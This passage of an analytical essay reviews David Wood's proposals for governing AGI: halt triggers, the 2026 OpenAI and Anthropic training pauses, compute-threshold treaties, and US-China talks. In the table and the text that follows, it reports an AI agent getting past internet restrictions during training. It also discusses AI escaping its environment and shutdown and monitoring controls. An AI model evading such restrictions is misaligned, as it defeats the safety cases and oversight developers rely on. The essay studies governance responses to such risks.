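The book doesn't provide a measurable trigger either. *Uplifting politics* explains how to improve regulators but not what measurement, test result or event should make them stop a project. The enforcement chapter sets two imprecise conditions. It calls for drastic action when the gap between the principles and industry practice "grows too large", and for a halt when measures to close the gap are blocked.

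Suppose a company spends heavily on research into how its neural networks work but makes slow progress. It has not upheld the principle *reject opacity*, but nobody has blocked its efforts to do so. The company could argue that it may continue, while a critic could argue that not understanding the networks is itself an obstacle and that work must stop. A regulator could settle the purchasing agent's case much more easily with a rule such as "stop if an alarm goes uninvestigated for 24 hours".

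### The company pauses of 2026

Two companies provide examples of a halt without a regulator. The table draws on IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) and Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) for OpenAI, and on Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026) for Anthropic. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

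| | Wood's proposed halt | OpenAI, September 2026 | Anthropic, announced 30 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who decides** | Wood does not say | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| **Trigger** | Developers cannot uphold a principle, and something blocks the remedy | An AI agent got past internet restrictions during training | No incident; the company wanted better security and alignment first |
| **What stops** | All further development of the technology | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | Pretraining of its next model |
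| **How long** | Until developers can uphold the principles again | Until 1 October, 11 days after the incident | At least six weeks, from November to January |

OpenAI's pause looks more like Toyota's cord. The company's safety case, a structured argument that its training was safe, assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. When that assumption failed, OpenAI stopped the affected training run and later extended the pause to its other most capable models. The wider pause was probably shorter than 11 days, because Condon reports the decision came hours after an announcement on Friday 25 September. It was OpenAI's second halt in three months, and the company expected to need more.

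While the pause was still in force, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). This would be a clearer trigger than Wood's, since a run without the documents could not continue. But if a company judges its own documents, it can decide they are good enough.

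Anthropic combined its delay with the kind of staff transfer that Wood recommends. Rojas reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more powerful models to projects that included alignment. The delay also gave competitors time to catch up. Amodei says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If Anthropic were three months ahead, a six-week delay would use up half its lead.

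A company will sometimes slow down without being forced to, but outsiders cannot count on it. Commenting on earlier slowdowns, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler said the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions (Fortune, 2026). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questioned whether the industry should police itself at all, noting that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. Amodei now proposes legislation that includes outside testing, embedded evaluators and limits on the speed of AI development, but he rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable.

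### Applying the principles to themselves

The remaining enforcement principle, *build consensus regarding principles*, covers revision. Wood wants the public to discuss the principles widely and feel ownership of them. He does not regard the list as final, and proposes to test each principle against the 12 principles on goals and solutions.

Reviewers could test the halt principle against Wood's own standards. They would *clarify externalities* by identifying its effects on outsiders, such as patients who wait longer for a treatment that AI might have found. They would *promote verifiability* by asking whether an outsider could show that the conditions for a halt had been met. An outsider currently could not, because Wood has not defined the conditions precisely, so the principle needs revision by those standards.

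Wood wants careful review before any change to the principles, and laws that legislators can amend promptly when review shows a need. Flexible laws can keep up with technology, but they also give a company that has had to stop a reason to lobby for weaker rules. A legislature could weaken that incentive by specifying that amendments cannot end a halt already in force.

### The Oligarch Control Problem

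Wood relies on democratic politics, which assumes that the public will keep enough power to control companies. He questioned this assumption in December 2025 in "The Oligarch Control Problem", a set of notes on dw2. He argues that once AGI can do almost every job better than people, most people will have no economic value, and the few who own the AGI systems will no longer depend on them. He calls these owners oligarchs and thinks the danger they pose deserves as much attention as the danger of AI escaping control.

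Wood expects rival oligarchs to fear attack, especially if a new advance could give one of them a brief but decisive advantage, and so to consider striking first. He therefore rejects the reassurance that they would keep each other in check, and also the reassurance that decent people would share their wealth. Oligarchs need not be bad people, he says, but when their own survival is at stake, they will put it ahead of everyone else's welfare.

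The argument does not show that AGI would have only a few owners, and a government could tax or nationalise the systems. But it would have to act before it lost the power to do so. Strikes don't work against an employer who needs no workers, and a state that relies on income tax loses revenue when wages disappear. Wood concludes that the public must use its influence before AGI arrives.

### The design commitments of July 2026

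Wood returned to the problem in a 2026 dw2 post, *Design commitments for trustworthy technoprogressive governance*. It starts from the premises that emerging technologies could transform human life and that institutions determine whether people can use them safely and fairly. Wood develops 28 commitments from these premises: seven on moral standing and flourishing, eight on sound knowledge, and 13 on power and risk. He derived them from one of his earlier essays and does not present them as a new edition of the 2022 principles, but the two lists overlap.

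Wood still wants people to ask what a technology is for before they ask whether they can build it, to watch for disinformation and fat tails, and to be able to correct and constrain powerful systems. He now also calls for whistleblower protection and asks institutions to state their predictions in advance so that others can check them. For technologies that could escape during a test, including misaligned AI, he wants clear evidence of safety at the design stage.

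The largest additions concern entrenched power. Under one commitment, designers of institutions should expect powerful people and organisations to resist scrutiny, exploit loopholes and undermine reform. Another sets an exceptionally high burden of proof for any arrangement that would be very hard to reverse. A third is to build new foundations of government while existing institutions still have the money and authority to do so. Wood says that "society" in the abstract cannot do this, and that proposals must identify the institutions responsible, their funding and their powers. This is a better standard than the one met by the coalition of the willing in 2022, but Wood does not fully meet it himself. He lists types of institution, such as legislatures and organised labour, without giving any of them a particular task.

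None of the 28 commitments repeats the 2022 rule that development must halt when developers cannot uphold the principles. Wood asks for "enforceable constraints" and prefers measures that people can halt or reverse, but he describes the list as a design checklist, not legislation.

Wood acknowledges seven unsolved problems, starting with how to stop powerful organisations from blocking, capturing or ignoring good institutions. Another is how to tell when time is running out for reform. He suggests watching for a falling share of national income going to workers, fewer entry-level jobs in occupations exposed to AI, and regulators who depend on money from the companies they regulate. He gives no thresholds yet, and calls for urgent research to develop the indicators.

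Wood's possible remedies would give the public a source of power that does not depend on wages. They include citizens' funds that own shares in AI companies, taxes on scarce computing power, new kinds of union, and protected budgets for regulators. He doesn't assume any one would be enough. He ends by asking readers which commitments they disagree with, which are too vague, and which he could most easily remove.

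## Should countries set conditions on AGI or pause it?

In 2022 Wood wanted countries to set conditions on AGI development and then let it continue. By August 2025 he wanted a worldwide pause first, lasting until people could be highly confident that an AGI would be beneficial. He didn't favor a ban in 2022 because it was hard to draw a line between ordinary AI and AI that could become AGI, and he has only partly solved that problem. Governments have done much less than he asked for in either year. In November 2026 some promised to share test results and warnings, but they did not promise to slow down.

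### The international plan of 2022

If a country adopts the principles alone, companies elsewhere can skip the safety work and reach the market sooner, and if one of their systems fails catastrophically, the damage may still cross borders. In Transpolitica's *To AGI or not AGI?*, Wood therefore proposes that a first group of countries adopt the principles together. The group would impose economic sanctions and other restrictions on outside countries whose technology projects failed to comply, and it would add members until it covered the world. In the Transpolitica chapter on success factors, he suggests the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, as a possible starting point.

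The G7 countries are used to working together, but China is not a member, and China and the United States lead the world in AI. Wood warns that people distrust rules that outsiders impose on them, and China would probably distrust G7 rules backed by sanctions for that reason. By 2024 he was insisting that any agreement include both China and the United States.

### Why Wood preferred conditions to a ban

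Wood thought countries would accept conditions more readily than a ban, because conditions rule out dangerous shortcuts but not AGI itself. A ban would also mean giving up the benefits people hope for. Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI company DeepMind, wanted to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve problems such as cancer and climate change. Wood expected many people to resent losing that chance unless narrower AI and other technologies could solve the same problems, and in 2022 nobody knew whether they could.

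A ban also has to specify what it forbids. In 2021, four DeepMind researchers suggested that reinforcement learning might be enough to produce general intelligence. Most AI researchers disagreed, but Wood thought it rash to dismiss the idea. If it was right, enlarging an existing system might produce an AGI, so a ban would have to cover that too. Almost any other improvement to AI could also bring AGI closer, and Wood thought it extremely unlikely that the world would halt all such work.

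He proposed instead that the law require developers to put as much effort and money into AI's safety and benefits as into its capabilities. The safety work would include research into where the threshold between narrow AI and AGI lies and how to detect a system approaching it.

Companies could easily get round this rule. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful, so a company could count it as safety spending while improving its product. Equal spending also doesn't guarantee equal progress. If the capability research succeeded and the safety research failed, the company would have obeyed the law but still increased the danger.

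Wood did not rule out a ban. He wrote that countries with very different politics might support one if they saw a strong enough argument that AGI remained too risky despite all the principles.

### The four choices of 2024

On dw2 in November 2024, Wood compared four policies on superintelligence. They differ mainly in how many organisations could legally build it.

| Policy | What the law would allow | Main objection |
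|---|---|---|
| Be careful | Many organisations may build superintelligence, but governments urge them to do much more safety work | Some will cut corners to win the race, and careful ones will fall behind |
| Restrict superintelligence | Only one organisation in the world may build it | Even a careful organisation could lose control of it |
| Pause superintelligence | Nobody may take specified steps towards it until people know how to make it safe | The pause may collapse as the necessary computing power spreads |
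| Pause all new AI | Nobody may make basic improvements to AI's capabilities until these clearly cannot lead to superintelligence | It would also block safer AI that could persuade countries to join |

Every approach except "be careful" also requires more global cooperation than seems possible, sustained for an implausibly long time. These approaches could hold back AI that would help with other dangers.

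Wood prefers to pause superintelligence. He thinks rival countries could agree to this out of self-interest, since nobody gains by winning "a suicide race". But they would also have to believe that passive AI, which answers and assists without goals or autonomy of its own, could provide most of the benefits they want. Countries that gave up their own projects would receive a guaranteed share of those benefits. A pause on all new AI would weaken this offer, because passive AI would have to stop improving as well.

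The closest alternative to Wood's choice is to authorise a single organisation to build superintelligence. Supporters argue that some rogue group will eventually be able to build it, so a carefully chosen team should do it first. Wood replies that this team might fail too, and that a pause could last longer than they think. He argues that narrow AI could help inspectors monitor laboratories, and that as people came to understand the danger, fewer would want to build superintelligence and more would report those who tried. A longer pause is plausible only if monitoring improves at least as fast as ways of hiding a project, which Wood expects but does not demonstrate.

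Wood would let the policy change depending on progress in a "science of intelligence" that could predict, before anyone switches on a new AI, what it will be able to do. If that science went badly, countries would move to a pause on all new AI. If it went well, they could let a single organisation proceed. He doesn't specify what would count as going well or badly, so the countries could disagree about when to change policy.

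### Putting the pause first

In August 2025 Wood wrote on dw2 that the biggest priority was now to pause any new type of AI that could lead to an AGI capable of improving itself, and no longer to work out how to govern AGI as it comes into existence. This reverses the burden of proof in the 2022 principles, which let development continue unless something triggered a halt. Under the pause, development could not continue until people had good reason to expect a beneficial result.

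Wood put the chance that the world will pause at about two in three, and stressed that this was a rough estimate. One critic online put it at 1%, and another called a pause impossible.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a good future is 60% with a pause and 20% without one. The overall chance is then about 47% if Wood is right about how likely a pause is, and about 20% if the critic is right. A pause is the better policy on either estimate. But if it almost certainly won't happen, the outcome depends almost entirely on how well countries manage AGI without one, so the 2022 conditions deserve more of the effort.

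Wood's main precedent is the nuclear arms race. He argues that American and Soviet leaders changed their attitude to ever larger arsenals in the 1980s, after scientists described nuclear winter. That supports his view that fear of a shared disaster can change how rivals act. The precedent is weaker evidence for a complete stop to AGI development, because both sides kept thousands of warheads and inspectors can count missiles more easily than they can check what a computer is doing.

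Wood lists five steps towards a pause. People must first understand that superintelligence could cause a catastrophe within decades or even years. Governments then need to identify bottlenecks where they could apply controls, such as the few companies that provide essential services for making advanced chips. Independent monitors and tamperproof remote shutdown would let countries check on one another instead of relying on trust. Countries would also need to see that AI under these controls could still bring great benefits. Finally, they should be ready to start with a simple agreement among a few signatories and strengthen it later.

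### Has Wood answered his own objection?

When a reader, Bill Trowbridge, said that the line between better AI and AGI was hard to draw, Wood agreed but said this was not a reason to give up. He recommended *A Narrow Path*, a plan by the campaign group ControlAI, as a starting point.

This answer is better than it may seem, because a government can impose a pause without knowing exactly where AI becomes dangerous. Governments set speed limits without knowing how fast each driver could go before crashing. They could similarly ban steps well short of the danger, such as very large training runs, and accept that this would also prevent some harmless AI.

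But a fixed limit weakens over time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after five years, a training run would achieve as much as one 243 times larger does today. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit or stop the research that makes training more efficient.

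Passive AI can also become active without new training, so a limit on training would not prevent the change. The hypothetical laboratory could sell its neural network as an adviser that recommends which invoices a manager should pay. A customer could then write a short program that carries out the recommendations and feeds the results back to the network, turning the adviser into a purchasing agent.

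Wood's answer to the objection is therefore good enough to start a pause, but it doesn't identify all the AI that could safely continue during one. This is a serious gap because he relies on safe AI to make the pause attractive.

### Safer AI as an alternative

After a conference in Istanbul, Wood (2025) warned in *An audacious singularity analogy* that people who hear only "pause" or "sacrifice" will rebel, especially if they expect AI to cure ageing. He wants developers to offer them an alternative, such as "Scientist AI", a term favoured by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, or Anthony Aguirre's "Tool AI". Such systems would be transparent and controllable and would lack the drive to improve themselves.

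He compares safer AI to clean energy. Pleading with people to use less coal achieved little, but they will switch willingly once clean power is cheaper. In the same way, developers might move to safer AI without being forced.

The comparison is weak because electricity from a wind farm runs a kettle just as well as electricity from coal, whereas an AI without autonomy lacks something that many customers want. A company buys an AI purchasing agent because the agent acts by itself. Safer designs could still make a pause easier to accept, particularly for medical research, where good answers may matter more than independent action. Wood concedes that powerful interests will resist the change and calls finding the line between safe and dangerous AI "a tough challenge".

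In February 2026 Wood extended the argument by proposing experiments to rejuvenate middle-aged mice. He argued that if today's technology could make progress against ageing, fewer people would accept the risks of superintelligence in the hope of living longer. He presents this as a hypothesis. He is also the part-time executive director of the foundation that runs the experiments, so he has an interest in it. He wrote that such projects should complement "selective AI pauses", not replace them.

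### Three rival proposals

ControlAI's plan has three phases. First, new laws and institutions would prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. Second, international institutions would stop rivalry between countries from undermining these controls. Third, scientists would use the time to learn how to build powerful AI that people can control. Wood's 2024 summary of the restrictions includes bans on AI that can break out of its environment and on AI that improves other AI at machine speed. Developers would need licences for training, computing power and applications.

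National regulators would do much of the enforcement, and ControlAI wants them to have "adequate independence from political decision-making". *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, an essay with case studies of Chinese technology, finance and energy policy, questions whether China would allow this. If China did not, other countries could not rely on a Chinese regulator's word that a laboratory had complied.

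The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) depends less on that kind of trust. The United States and China would lead it together. The researchers estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the rules elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

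The agreement would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ computing operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's law. Runs above 10²² would need approval and monitoring. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds a lower ceiling of 10²³ for further training of an existing model. Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into a monitored facility.

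These limits work together because a small hidden cluster could not quickly train a prohibited model. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, 16 chips would need almost two years of continuous work to reach 10²⁴ operations, although they could pass 10²² in about a week.

Because better algorithms would undermine the limits, the agreement also restricts research into more efficient training and chips. Inspectors from both countries would work at the monitored facilities, and each country would also use its own intelligence services. Members could respond to a violation with sanctions and, as a last resort, with narrow cyber or military attacks. Scher and colleagues hope that giving countries other options first would make war less likely, but a nuclear power might not treat an attack on its data centre as narrow.

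They acknowledge other drawbacks. The United States would give up its technological lead, authoritarian governments could misuse the monitoring, and a country that kept its chips could break the agreement quickly. They also accept that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist.

In *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*, Glenn (2025) expects AGI to emerge and asks how to manage it. Jerome Glenn leads the Millennium Project, a think tank that put 22 questions to 55 experts and leaders, then asked an international panel to rate possible regulations and systems of global governance. Wood helped write the questions and conducted some of the interviews. He praises the book for keeping AGI separate from the problems of present-day AI, but notes that it includes many contradictory suggestions. These contradictions make it more useful as a guide to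 the options than as a finished treaty.

| | *A Narrow Path* | Scher and colleagues | Glenn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictions | Escaping and self-improving AI; licences for other powerful AI | Large training runs and research that leads towards superintelligence | Rules on creating, licensing and using AGI |
| Members | Individual countries first, then international institutions | The United States and China first, then as many others as possible | Countries worldwide, under one of several possible systems |
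| Checks | National regulators and licences | Chip tracking, inspectors, whistleblowers and intelligence services | Licensing, with other checks depending on the system chosen |
| End | The first phase aims at 20 years | When alignment research has a long record of success and other safeguards exist, perhaps after decades | Rules manage AGI's arrival, so there is no pause to end |

Glenn's approach is closest to Wood's position in 2022, and the other two are closer to his position since 2024. Scher and colleagues come closest to answering a question Wood left open, which is when to lift a pause. But "a long record of success" would not be enough on its own to justify lifting one, because methods that work on weaker AI might fail on superintelligence.

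### How far had governments gone by December 2026?

On 9 November 2026 France hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counts six countries and ten companies among the signatories. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries, including Britain and Japan, and nine companies. Four of the seven G7 countries are on the Dutch government's list, so the group looks a little like the coalition Wood imagined in 2022. But it has no sanctions for outsiders, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not join.

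The signatories promise a common framework for testing advanced models, a public repository of non-sensitive results, and protected channels for whistleblowers. Developers also promise to build mechanisms that can shut a model down, even during training. These mechanisms would let them pause, but the declaration has no rule about when they should. Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA says it lacks enforcement power.

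The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, have held talks on AI. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to create a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents, but Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. Two days before the leaders met again, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* pointed out that public statements had not explained who would staff the warning channel or what would follow an alert.

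At that meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

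These are the kind of simple first agreements that Wood recommends. They also resemble the early stages of MIRI's proposed path, in which the two countries set up secure communication channels before they negotiate limits on training. But those stages also include tracking chips within each country and giving notice of major training runs, and the announced terms of the dialogue include neither. The United States also tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting. Scher and colleagues would use export controls mainly against countries outside their proposed agreement, but the United States is using them against China, the country with which it would have to lead such an agreement.
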